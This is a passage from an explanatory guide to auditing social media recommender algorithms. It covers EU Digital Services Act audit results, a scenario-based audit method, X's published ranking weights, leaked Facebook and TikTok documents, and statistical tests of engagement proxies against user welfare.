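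FTI Consulting, which audited X, was the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions on risk assessment and mitigation. It found basic gaps in how X had assessed the influence of its recommenders. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation and the unsettled meaning of the law. X then hired another firm, BDO, which gave no conclusion on the matters under investigation. Albert notes that the Act doesn't require companies to keep the same auditor, but finds the change conspicuous.

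The overall verdicts look much harsher than this history suggests. In the first round, 18 of 19 platforms received negative overall opinions, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. The exception was Wikipedia, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*. For the second round, Gjorgjiev (2026) counts 19 negative opinions, one positive (the pornography site Stripchat) and one positive with comments (Snapchat). Yet KPMG (2026), one of the auditors, found that 79% of second-round opinions on individual obligations were positive and 6% negative, compared with 72% and 11% a year earlier. These figures are compatible because a platform can fail overall without failing most of its obligations. An auditor studying a recommender will therefore learn more from the pages on Articles 27, 34, 35 and 38 than from the overall verdict.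 Article 38 requires a feed option not based on profiling.

Other reviewers found fault with the methods. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined the reports on 19 platforms and search engines and found significant problems in how auditors verified transparency. A commentary from the Knight-Georgetown Institute concludes that, without clear standards, the effectiveness of the recommender audits depends on which firm does them and how it defines key terms. The third round of reports came out in late 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe a public library that lets an AI assistant search the reports and cite the original pages, which makes it much quicker to compare companies and years.

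### The risk-scenario audit

Meßmer and Degeling foresaw much of this in February 2023. They expected hired auditors to check mainly that platforms had carried out risk assessments, not whether the assessments were any good. They also warned of "audit-washing", in which platforms use audits to legitimise what they already do. They instead proposed a four-step audit that is built around concrete scenarios and can be used by both insiders and outsiders.

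The first step is planning. The audit team chooses one product, such as TikTok's For You feed, because a single platform may run several recommenders with different goals. It studies the company's strategy, the audience and the type of media, then decides whom to involve. Meßmer and Degeling want every audit to include affected people, ordinary users, civil society groups and researchers. Platform staff can help too, but the team has to consider whether involving them would compromise its independence.

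In the second step, the team breaks a broad risk into scenarios. Each scenario specifies who is affected, their relevant characteristics, the harm, the platform's part in it and any wider effect on society. In Meßmer and Degeling's example, the For You feed shows too many videos about self-harm to someone in their early twenties who is going through a personal crisis, which may worsen a wider mental health crisis among young adults. The team then ranks scenarios as high or normal priority by how many people they affect, whether the harm is reversible, what remedies exist and what the platform already does about it. Meßmer and Degeling reject the common practice of multiplying probability by severity because they think putting a number on damage to someone's self-esteem is too subjective and borders on cynicism.

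The third step is measurement. The team lists possible tests and ranks them by how much of the scenario each would detect and how difficult it would be. For the self-harm scenario, the team could:

- collect search results for related terms for 30 days
- run sock puppets with ages set between 18 and 25 that scroll for an hour a day and pause on videos about depression
- survey 1,000 regular users

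Meßmer and Degeling suggest that the first and third together might be enough to understand the platform's impact. Those two wouldn't be enough for a specification audit, because search results don't show what the feed recommends and users can't see why it recommended something. That audit would need at least the sock puppets, and preferably the weights.

In the last step, the team compares the results with the scenario, recommends changes and publishes enough detail for others to repeat the work. But repeating the audit exactly can give misleading results. If a platform responds by banning certain hashtags, a second audit that counts those hashtags will find less self-harm content, even if users have switched to new ones.

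The same template works for a broken promise. For the invented app, the affected party could be people who watch in bed, the harm could be an hour of lost sleep that they regret, and the platform's part could be a training label that counts autoplay as viewing. With this scenario, the auditor knows to request the definition of a viewed minute first.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

In a 2025 consultation on additional safety measures, Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, proposed that platforms collect safety metrics when they test recommenders on their own services. If platforms did so, the records of a launch test would show a change's effect on safety as well as engagement, and an auditor could see whether a company had released the change despite a bad safety result. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026)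 worry that platforms will game such metrics. They were still citing the proposal as a consultation in May 2026, so an auditor should treat it as a proposal unless Ofcom's current codes include it.

In the United States, the most relevant state law is Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act, which requires platforms to disclose almost exactly the records a specification auditor would ask for. According to Moehring and colleagues, platforms must disclose how they assess quality and users' explicit preferences, and how they weight these against engagement. They must also disclose every product experiment on more than 1,000 users, including any negative effects.

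Other state laws regulate the feed itself, and many have been challenged under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. By early 2025, courts had blocked several child safety laws while lawsuits continued. In late 2024, however, a federal district court allowed California's limits on algorithmic feeds for minors to take effect but blocked other parts of the same law. The judge distinguished ranking that conveys a point of view from ranking that serves a function, such as maximising time spent. If higher courts accept that distinction, states will have more room to regulate engagement objectives than moderation decisions. The cases move quickly, so an auditor needs to check a law's current status before relying on it.

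### What *Better Feeds* asks platforms to disclose

Moehring and colleagues want platforms to publish four kinds of information:

- every source of data used in ranking, including data from the company's other products
- the values in the ranking objective and the approximate size of their weights
- the metrics by which the company measures long-term value to users
- the metrics by which it judges the teams that build its recommenders

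The last item is unusual and probably the most revealing. A platform may track thousands of metrics, but the few it uses to judge a team's success show what the company wants most. Moehring and colleagues propose that independent auditors check these metrics, because a company could easily publish one set and use another.

Weights are awkward to publish because their size depends on the units. If a platform measured viewing in seconds instead of minutes, it could divide the weight by 60 without changing the ranking at all. *Better Feeds* therefore asks platforms that add up weighted terms to multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its term, which measures how much that term varies from item to item:

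$$\text{reported weight} = w_a \times \text{SD}(p_a)$$

In the invented app, suppose the standard deviation is 3 for predicted minutes, 0.10 for the predicted probability of a like and 0.03 for the predicted probability of a share. Multiplying the raw weights of 1, 2 and 5 by these standard deviations gives 3, 0.20 and 0.15. Shares have the largest raw weight but the least influence on the order, and minutes count 15 times as much as likes.

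Platforms would then report only which quarter of the list each adjusted weight falls into, along with the distribution of the weights. This would be enough to show that minutes dominate. An auditor who wants to know whether a comment deserves more weight than a like would still need the raw numbers, because a rare action with a large raw weight, such as a comment, might land in a low quarter. Where a model produces the score directly, the platform would instead report how it built the training labels or the reward.

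*Better Feeds* also asks for continuous *holdouts*, in which a randomly chosen group of users stays on an older version of the system so that the company can measure long-term effects. Each would last at least 12 months, and the platform would publish the combined results on retention, user experience and harms or benefits, such as changes in well-being. Auditors would have to inspect both versions, because a company could neglect the older one to make its new feed look better by comparison.

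### Trade secrets, privacy and gaming

Companies often treat their code as a trade secret, and competitors could learn a company's plans from its weights or team goals. In audits under the Digital Services Act, this is a reason to limit who reads the evidence but not to withhold it from the auditor, because the Act lets platforms remove sensitive passages from the published report. For public disclosure, Moehring and colleagues propose disclosing the quarters instead of exact weights, and would let authorities grant exceptions for team metrics that need more confidentiality. Published holdout results would show the combined effect of a year's changes without identifying any of them.

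The privacy objection is strongest for individual viewing histories, which can reveal a person's health or sexuality. It is weak for weights, label definitions and launch criteria, which describe the system rather than its users. Platforms can publish experiment results as totals. An auditor can ask for these records first and request individual data only when those records aren't enough.

Platforms can also object that creators will exploit whatever they learn about ranking. Ofcom's consultation names manipulation of recommenders by bad actors as a major risk. But creators already try to work out the secret rules. When Klug and colleagues interviewed TikTok creators, they found widespread theories about posting times and using many trending hashtags. Publishing exact weights might well help creators succeed. Confidential access for auditors avoids this problem, and publishing approximate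 weights reduces it. If creators who knew how much replies counted could rise in the feed by provoking angry ones, that would also show the auditor that replies are a poor proxy for value.

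## Read the objective from code, weights and internal documents

X, then called Twitter, published part of its ranking code in March 2023. It released the code of a newer system in January 2026 and expanded it in May and August. X is a good platform for learning to read a ranking objective because each release left out something different, so an auditor who read only one could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

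### Four releases, two sets of weights

Twitter's 2023 code was easy to misread because its main repository set every ranking weight to 0.0. *Engagement Weight Calculator* explains that the zeros were placeholders and that engineers could set each weight to anything from −10,000 to 10,000 without releasing new code. The real weights were in a second repository. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing saw no sign that the code was fake but called it "highly redacted" and incomplete.

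The January 2026 release had the opposite problem, with a clear formula but no numbers. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) dates it to 20 January and quotes Elon Musk, X's owner, promising to publish an update every four weeks. *X Algorithm Scoring*, from skills.sh, reproduces the pre-May scoring code, which adds up eighteen predicted actions. Each has a named weight, such as FAVORITE_WEIGHT for likes, but no value, so an outsider could see that likes counted but not how much.

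In May, X added a small trained version of its ranking model, Phoenix, as a download of about 3 gigabytes. Anyone could now run retrieval and ranking from start to finish and see how the scores change with a user's history. But the small model has only two layers, so its predictions can't stand in for those of the live system, and X still hadn't released the weights.

X finally published working weights on 13 August. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language article, reports that the release also contained filtering code, systems for scoring spam and abuse, and the code X uses to train and run Phoenix. According to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*, Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, said the purpose was to let people audit and criticise the ranking code.

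Published code is only evidence of what a company says it runs. Musk promised in July that outside reviewers would check the live system against the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), and an auditor should look for the results of such a review. In the meantime, auditors can run some simple checks themselves. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that the code puts suggestions of accounts to follow in sixth position. If test accounts kept seeing them in tenth position, the live system would differ from the published one. Seeing them in sixth position would be some evidence that the two match, but it wouldn't confirm any of the ranking weights.

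Auditors also need to read the code, not only its documentation. X's introduction to the May release lists fifteen predicted actions, while the earlier scoring code combined eighteen. The August model makes about sixty predictions.

### The August weights

The August column below comes from Antipov. Social Media Today, which drew on a Business Insider analysis of the code, gives the same figures after rounding. The 2023 column comes from PostEverywhere, a software vendor that tabulated the older weights.

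| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Follow the author | Not in the table | 4 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Quote | Not in the table | 5 |
| Send in a private message | Not in the table | 5 |
| Copy the link | Not in the table | 20 |
| Block the author | Part of "negative feedback", −74 | −31.2 |
| Press "not interested" | Part of "negative feedback", −74 | −43.2 |
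| Mute the author | Part of "negative feedback", −74 | −58.8 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The largest positive weight in 2023, at 75, was for a reply that the post's author then engaged with. An ordinary reply had 27 times the weight of a like in 2023 and 10 times in August 2026. The drop may mean that X now values replies less. But a different model makes the predictions now, and if it predicts higher reply probabilities than the old one did, a smaller weight could have the same effect.

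Small weights can also mislead. X gives each predicted second of viewing a weight of only 0.004, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* calculates that 125 seconds would add as much as a certain like. But likes are never certain, so if the model predicts 10 seconds of viewing and an 8% chance of a like, each adds 0.04. This assumes that the model passes plain seconds to the formula, which an auditor would have to confirm. If it does, viewing time could have one of the largest effects on the feed despite having the smallest weight in the configuration.

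### Why a weight is not an exchange rate

After the August release, people began to claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which is the ratio of the two weights (234 to 0.5). Social Media Today likewise describes some of the weights as points "per action". X's engineers added a comment to the code on 14 August to correct this reading, because each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take an action, not a count of past actions.

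The two posts below have invented probabilities, and the example leaves out every action except likes, replies and reports.

| | Post A | Post B | Post A, with a lower chance of a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.0200 | 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.0400 | 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.0200 |
| Reply | 0.01 × 5 = 0.0500 | 0.002 × 5 = 0.0100 | 0.01 × 5 = 0.0500 |
| Report | 0.0002 × −234 = −0.0468 | 0.00001 × −234 = −0.0023 | 0.00005 × −234 = −0.0117 |
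| Score | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.058 |

Post A might be a provocative remark about politics. It is five times as likely as Post B to get a reply, but it ranks below B because the model predicts a 1 in 5,000 chance that this viewer will report it. If that chance were 1 in 20,000, A would rank first. A viewer with a lower predicted chance of reporting A could therefore see it above B at the same time.

The ratio of 468 between the report and like weights means only that, for one viewer and one post, a rise of 0.0001 in the chance of a report cancels a rise of 0.0468 in the chance of a like. X's engineers explain that the report weight is so large because a report is, on average, over 1,000 times less likely than a like. If it were exactly 1,000 times less likely, the average report term would be 0.468 times the size of the average like term. So reports don't dominate the typical score, although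 they can decide the position of an unusual post.

Rarity doesn't show that 468 is right for users, though. That depends on how much harm or annoyance a report indicates, which tests of the proxy would have to establish. The numbers also reflect platform goals. *Engagement Weight Calculator* quotes X's 2023 documentation as saying that engineers "periodically adjusted" the weights to "optimize for platform metrics", much as Instagram's engineers do, so nobody may ever have judged what a like or a report is worth to the person using the app.

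The ranking in this example also depends on predicting rare events accurately. Post A overtakes Post B when its report probability falls below about 0.000096, or roughly 1 in 10,500. An auditor would need around 100 reports, and so about a million views, to measure a rate that low to within about 20% either way. X has that much data for broad kinds of post but not for most single posts, so the model has to generalise from similar posts and viewers.

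### Rules before and after the sum

In its introduction to the May code, X writes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". That describes how the model makes its predictions. People at X still decide how to use them, and the August configuration contains many of those decisions.

One of them raises X's weight on replies from 5 to 20 for an author's original posts when the viewer and the author follow each other. Post A, with its original report probability, would then score 0.173 instead of 0.023 and easily beat Post B, unless B's author had the same bonus. An auditor who copied "reply: 5" from a table would get the wrong order for many posts by mutual followers.

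Another of X's rules can lift one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers towards the fifteenth or sixteenth position, if the post has had fewer than 1,000 views. This helps small accounts more than the predictions alone would, so an auditor should look for rules like it when a platform promises to give new voices a chance.

The discount for repeated authors shows why it's risky to infer behaviour from the name of a setting. Antipov reports a decay of 0.5 and a floor of 0.25, which sounds as if the second post by an author keeps half its score and the third a quarter. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* instead gives multipliers of 0.625 for the second post, 0.4375 for the third and about 0.34 for the fourth. The two accounts agree if the rule is

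$$\text{multiplier} = 0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5^{k}$$

where $k$ is the number of posts by the same author that X has already ranked above this one. An auditor can avoid the mistake by running the function on a few made-up posts.

X compresses negative total scores into a narrow band just above zero, which keeps those posts below every other post. Without this step, some later discounts would raise negative scores instead of lowering them. For example, multiplying a score of −0.04 by 0.75, the discount for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, gives −0.03.

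Filters can override the score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 checks that X applies only when the viewer doesn't follow the author. Some rely on a spam detector that X has tuned to catch as much spam as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. A post that the detector wrongly labels can disappear from strangers' feeds, however high its score, while still reaching followers. Bell (2026), in *X is testing a tool*, reports that X is testing a tool that lets people see whether this has happened to them. According to Antipov, participants can download a file summarising the labels that may have limited their visibility over the past month. An auditor could ask volunteers to donate these files to help separate filtered posts from those that merely scored badly.

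The code also reveals two problems for sock-puppet audits. X stores scored posts for three minutes, and if at least 500 are available, a refresh within that time can reuse them without running the model again. An auditor whose accounts refreshed every minute could count one set of scores as three separate samples. X also reorders some posts after ranking to keep advertisements away from unsuitable material, so posts don't always appear in order of score.

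### What X left out

*What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August release, lists many of the gaps. Each one stops an auditor from answering a particular question.

| Not in the release | What an auditor can't determine |
|---|---|
| The trained parameters of the production model | The probabilities, and so the score, of any real post |
| The data used to train it | Whose behaviour the model learned from, and whose it predicts badly |
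| The prompts for Grox, the service that classifies posts | What X counts as spam or abuse in practice |
| Some rule files, and several cut-offs that X replaced with 9.99 | How severe a post must be before X limits it |
| The code that builds a user's action history | Which past actions influence the predictions |
| The launch metrics | Why X chose these weights and not others |

The first two gaps are the most serious for a specification audit. Suppose the model regularly underestimates how often teenagers will report a certain kind of video. The weight of −234 would look strict in the code, but it would multiply a prediction that was too low, and the videos would stay in teenagers' feeds. An auditor can't find this error by reading the formula. X would have to supply its predictions and the actual report rates for each age group.

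The last gap has one partial exception. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that X has documented a single change from beginning to end, the bonus for people who follow each other. An auditor can reasonably ask X for the same record of every other change.

Public code may also not show whether X has switched a feature on. In November, three months after Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reported that the feed wrongly treats outrage as interest, X added labels for posts that seem to fish for replies. X's description of the label says its ranking ignores predicted replies to such posts. By early December the live configuration was looking up these labels for the top 200 candidates, but the final switch for this change was not in the public code. The change is probably active, since there would be little point in looking up the labels otherwise, but an audit report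 should still record it as unconfirmed.

### Why an audit must name a version

The weights in the August table were out of date within weeks. X changed the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.27 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 at the start of December.

X reduced the weights on "not interested" and reports relative to likes, even though these figures suggest that it was paying more and more attention to what users dislike. It had raised the weight on likes from 0.5 to 0.708. "Not interested" therefore fell from 86 times the weight of a like to 79 times, and reports, whose weight stayed at −234, fell from 468 times to about 330. Multiplying every weight by the same number would leave the order of the weighted sums unchanged, so an auditor should compare ratios between weights rather than follow one weight on its own.

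Changes of this size can reverse a ranking. Suppose Post A has a report probability of 0.00007 and everything else in the example stays the same, including the weight of 5 on replies. With the August weights, A scores 0.054 and B scores 0.048, so A ranks higher. The December weight on likes raises A to 0.062 and B to 0.064, so B ranks higher. Two auditors could therefore test the same posts in different months and correctly reach opposite conclusions.

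This problem predates the 2026 releases. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted soon after the 2023 release that X had already updated the file of weights once. Amnesty International's *X's Recommender System and the 2024 Racist Riots* (2025) used the 2023 code to help explain events in summer 2024. No better public evidence existed, but X could have changed any of the weights in the sixteen months between the release and those events.

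The feed can change even if the weights don't. In October 2026 Musk said that X was developing models to predict viewing time and completed reading more accurately, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Better predictions would reorder posts even with the same weights. Some settings also differ between users on the same day, because X assigns people to experiments and applies a special filter under Brazilian electoral law.

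An auditor should therefore record the exact version of the code, using the identifier that the repository assigns to each saved change. The auditor should also record the data collection dates, each account's country and, if X discloses it, each account's experimental group. The finding then applies to that version, and the auditor would need to repeat the test on several versions to make a general claim about "X's algorithm".

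### Facebook's points for interactions

Facebook didn't publish its weights. Outsiders learned them from documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, took from the company in 2021. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Wall Street Journal, 2021) reported how Facebook scored "meaningful social interactions". A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text 5, and a significant comment or reshare 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to how close the people interacting were.

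Closeness is a sensible part of "meaningful", and a long comment takes more effort than a like, but the points didn't depend on what people wrote. A cousin's insults could earn the same 30 points as condolences. According to the Journal, Facebook's researchers had warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it now did better on the platform.

Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of The Washington Post, in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021), reported that from 2017 Facebook gave every reaction emoji, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Facebook lowered the weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Its staff then found that users saw less misinformation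 and less disturbing material, and were as active as before.

In that last result, Facebook's own data did not support the defence companies often give for a weight, that users would leave without it. The documents also show why an auditor should ask for old weights as well as current ones. The current weight on the angry face would look harmless, but the history shows that Facebook kept some weight on it for more than a year after its staff had confirmed the problem.

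### Company goals in leaks and court records

Code shows what a system maximises today, and internal documents can show what the company hoped to achieve by it. For example, the New York Times reported in 2021 that the leaked TikTok document containing its scoring formula gave adding daily active users as the "ultimate goal", and named retention and time spent as the two measures TikTok had chosen to optimise to reach it. Optimising these measures is compatible with TikTok's stated mission of bringing people joy, but the measures would not reveal a failure to achieve that mission.

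Court cases have produced similar material about Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta says publicly that Facebook's goal is to show people posts "that you find valuable", and Zuckerberg told Congress that the company didn't give its teams the goal of maximising time spent. In February 2026, at a trial in Los Angeles over whether social media had harmed a young user, the plaintiff's lawyer showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015. According to Reuters, Zuckerberg's emails set out aims to increase time spent by double-digit percentages. Zuckerberg replied that Meta used to have such goals but had since changed its approach.

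The lawyer also produced a 2022 document with "milestones" for Instagram, under which daily use would rise from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. Zuckerberg described these as a way for senior managers to check how the company was doing, not as goals for teams. The milestones would have a large effect on the feed if they decided bonuses or launches, but none if nobody acted on them. To find out, an auditor would ask for the launch decisions from those years and count how often Instagram released a change that reduced time spent. If Instagram had repeatedly rejected such changes, that would be much stronger evidence that the milestones were targets than the 2022 document alone.

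According to the judge's November 2025 opinion in an antitrust case against Meta, posts from friends account for 17% of the time Americans spend on Facebook and 7% on Instagram. These figures don't establish what the ranking optimises for, since people may prefer videos by strangers. But they do show how far the product has moved since Facebook promised meaningful interaction in 2018.

The most useful documents for a specification audit record how a company judged a particular change. NPR reported on one in 2024, after Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok became public with faulty redactions. TikTok had tested a tool that let teenagers limit their daily use, with a default of 60 minutes. Average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. TikTok released the tool anyway, and according to the complaint it measured success by whether media coverage improved public trust in the platform. A parent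 would probably have assumed the tool was meant to reduce use.

TikTok said the complaint took outdated documents out of context. Auditors should take that objection seriously, because lawyers choose exhibits to win cases, and a single employee's message may never have become policy. Auditors can ask who wrote each document, who approved it, which product it covered and whether the company later acted on it. If the company says a goal has lapsed, it should be able to produce a document showing what replaced it.

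## Test whether each proxy tracks the value it stands for

Ranking weights show which behaviours a platform rewards, but not whether those behaviours indicate something users value. The invented video app's weights make sense only if people tend to be glad they watched the videos they watch longest, like or share. An auditor can check this by asking a sample of viewers which videos they were glad they watched and comparing their answers with their behaviour.

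### The procedure

1. Draw a random sample of viewings, including videos that people skipped.
2. Collect a direct measure of value for each one.
3. Compare that measure between viewings with and without each behaviour.
4. Repeat the comparison among the highest-ranked items.
5. Repeat it within groups of users and types of content.
6. Repeat it after the platform has optimised the behaviour for some months.

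The auditor should choose a direct measure that fits what the platform promises. If the promise is "time well spent", the auditor might ask people the next day whether they are glad they watched a video. Asking straight away gets more answers but misses any regret that sets in later. The auditor can also ask people to list the topics they want to see at a time when nothing on the screen is tempting them.

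Two behaviours used as proxies for the same value can move in opposite directions. *CLEAR* (2026) compares Instagram Reels recommendations that matched a viewer's declared interests with other recommendations. Viewers liked 11.55% of the matched videos and 9.90% of the others, and the ratio of positive to negative taps on the content controls was more than twice as high for matched videos. But viewers spent 10% less time on each matched video and skipped more of them within three seconds. If declared interests are the right measure of value, likes rose with value here while viewing time fell. The comparison wasn't randomised, though, so viewing time may have been lower only because the matched videos were shorter.

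The auditor should also test what each behaviour adds to the others. People who share a video have often liked it too, and the app's score counts both. The weight on shares is therefore justified only if people are gladder to have seen the videos they liked and shared than the videos they only liked.

The sample needs to include skipped videos because skipping is one of the behaviours being tested. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. People have then seen enough to judge the video, but their answers can't show whether a quick skip means dissatisfaction. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes surveys at Meta that were triggered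 at random, whether people had watched the video or skipped it.

### Who answers, and what the answers mean

Kuaishou shows its question on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of those questions get a click, so Kuaishou gets less than one answer per 10,000 views. If 2% of the people asked respond and 70% of the respondents are glad, the share of glad people among everyone asked could in principle be anywhere from 1.4% to 99.4%.

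Weighting narrows the gap. Bakhshi and colleagues estimated each user's chance of responding from their age, region, activity and time on the platform, and gave more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom respond. For example, if light users are half of the people asked but only a fifth of those who answer, each of their answers should count 2.5 times.

Weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. If annoyed users close the survey more often than contented users of the same age and activity, the weighted result will still be too favourable. The auditor can check by picking a few hundred non-responders at random and paying them to answer. If 50% of them are content with the feed, compared with 70% of the original respondents, the original survey overstated users' satisfaction.

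The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. Platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that "Does this post make you angry?" often gets quite different answers from a question about whether it would make other people angry. Staff also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. One YouTube survey got round this by offering mostly favourable options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

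*We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) repeats an old complaint that researchers treat ratings as evenly spaced numbers. The step from "barely" to "somewhat" worth your time may be much larger than the step from "mostly" to "completely", so an auditor should report how many people chose each answer instead of relying on an average.

Careless or changeable answers make a proxy look worse than it is. Suppose the same people rate the same videos twice and their two sets of answers correlate at 0.64. To correct for the inconsistency, the auditor should divide the observed correlation between behaviour and answers by the square root of 0.64, which is 0.8. An observed correlation of 0.4 would imply a true one of 0.5.

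Companies can also choose a question because of the answers people give to it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. An auditor should therefore decide on the wording before seeing any results.

This test can also become circular. Li and colleagues support their questionnaire by showing that people who answered "satisfied" also engaged with the video more than usual. That is a fair check on the questionnaire, but an auditor couldn't use the same answers as independent proof that engagement tracks satisfaction.

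### The items that rank highest

A feed shows people the top of a ranking, so the auditor needs to know how much value the top items deliver. Suppose the proxy and the value are jointly normal with a correlation of $\rho$. If both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, items with a proxy score of $x$ have an average value of $\rho x$.

The top 1% of items by proxy average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy. If the proxy and the value have a correlation of 0.5, these items average only 1.33 standard deviations above the mean on the value, half the 2.67 that ranking by the value itself would give. About 1 in 15 of them has below-average value.

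| Correlation among all items | Average value of the top 1% by proxy | Correlation within the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 2.13 | 0.38 |

The correlations in the last column are weak because the top items all have similar proxy scores.

Real feeds can do worse than this arithmetic suggests. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook analysis from 2020 of posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 to 2%. Users were less likely to rate these posts "good for the world" than the average post, and more likely to rate them "bad for the world". If reach and value had been jointly normal with a positive correlation, the most widely seen posts would have been better than average, so either the correlation was negative or the relationship reversed near the top. An auditor can find such a reversal only by surveying enough top-ranked items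 separately.

Looking only at items that the feed showed creates a different error. Suppose candidate videos are split equally into four groups: engaging and good, engaging and poor, dull and good, and dull and poor. Engagement is then unrelated to quality. If the platform removes the videos that are both dull and poor, half of the remaining engaging videos are good but all of the remaining dull ones are, so engagement looks like a sign of poor quality. To avoid this, the auditor should ask the platform to insert a few randomly chosen candidates into the feed, or show them to recruited users.

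### Averages that hide a bad proxy

A behaviour can look like good evidence of value overall but be bad evidence in every comparison that matters. Here are invented results for 2,000 viewings in a feed that mixes friends' videos with strangers' videos.

| | Viewings with a reply | Glad they watched | Viewings without a reply | Glad they watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends' videos | 300 | 75% | 700 | 85% |
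| Strangers' videos | 50 | 30% | 950 | 50% |
| All videos | 350 | 69% | 1,650 | 65% |

Overall, people are slightly happier with the videos they replied to than with other videos. But when friends' and strangers' videos are considered separately, people are less happy with the ones they replied to in both groups. The overall figure is misleading because people reply more often to friends and also value friends' videos more. A positive weight on replies would favour friends, which may be good, but it would also favour each friend's more annoying videos. There is evidence that replies on X conflict with what users say they value.

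Totals can hide differences between groups of users in the same way. Suppose 80% of viewings are by adults and 20% by teenagers, and both groups reply equally often. Adults are glad of 80% of the videos they reply to and teenagers of 40%, while both groups are glad of 60% of the others. Users overall are then glad of 72% of the videos they reply to and 60% of the others, so replies look like a good sign, even though for teenagers they are a bad sign by 20 percentage points.

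An auditor should choose the groups in advance, because anyone who tests enough groups will find a bad result by chance. Small groups and rare behaviours need larger samples. If 1% of viewings lead to a share, a random sample of 10,000 viewings contains only about 100 shares. The auditor can sample extra viewings that led to a share and give each one less weight when calculating overall figures.

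### Why longer sessions can mean more or less welfare

Time spent is an especially difficult proxy because people can keep watching after they have stopped wanting to. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this mathematically by giving each user two sets of preferences, one for an impulsive self that reacts to the item on the screen and one for a reflective self that thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app.

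After each item, the reflective self wants to continue with probability $q$. Until it has had enough, each item brings the user an average value of $v$, but the user forgoes $W$, the value of doing something else. The impulsive self insists on one more item with probability $p$, which the paper calls "moreishness", like that of potato chips. Once the reflective self has had enough, further items bring no value, and the user still forgoes $W$ for each one.

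The reflective self wants $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and impulse adds $p/(1-p)$ more. This gives

$$\text{session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{welfare} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If welfare would be negative, the reflective self never opens the app. The table uses $v = 2$ and $W = 1$.

| Feed | $q$ | $p$ | Items watched | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moreish | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
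| Somewhat moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will accept | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer, not moreish | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A platform that saw sessions grow from 5 items to 10 couldn't tell from session length whether welfare had doubled or disappeared. If it kept making the feed more moreish, sessions would lengthen until the user suddenly quit. A change that makes the feed more moreish can also make items more enjoyable, in which case welfare may rise at first and fall later.

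The platform in the model wants to make users happy, so the result doesn't depend on greed. The platform fails because it assumes that users' behaviour shows what they want. But in the model, the reflective self's preferences count as the real ones. Someone who thinks an impulsive pleasure counts for as much as a considered one would see less harm in the longer sessions.

An auditor can look for moreishness by asking people how long they wanted to spend and comparing that with how long they stayed. If they wanted 5 items and watched 9, the excess of 4 equals $p/(1-p)$, so $p$ is 0.8. The auditor can also survey people after their sessions and plot satisfaction against session length. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when impulse outlasts interest ($p > q$), satisfaction falls once sessions pass a certain length. The auditor should compare sessions by the same person, because people who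 like the app more may also use it for longer.

### What a good weight depends on

Suppose the survey shows that shares are better evidence of value than likes. It might seem obvious that shares deserve more weight. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, show why that doesn't follow. They judge each behaviour by three criteria:

- **Value-faithfulness:** how much more likely the user is to take the action on a more valuable item than on a less valuable one
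- **Noisiness:** how much error there is in the platform's predictions of the action
- **Strategy-robustness:** how costly it is for creators to manipulate the action

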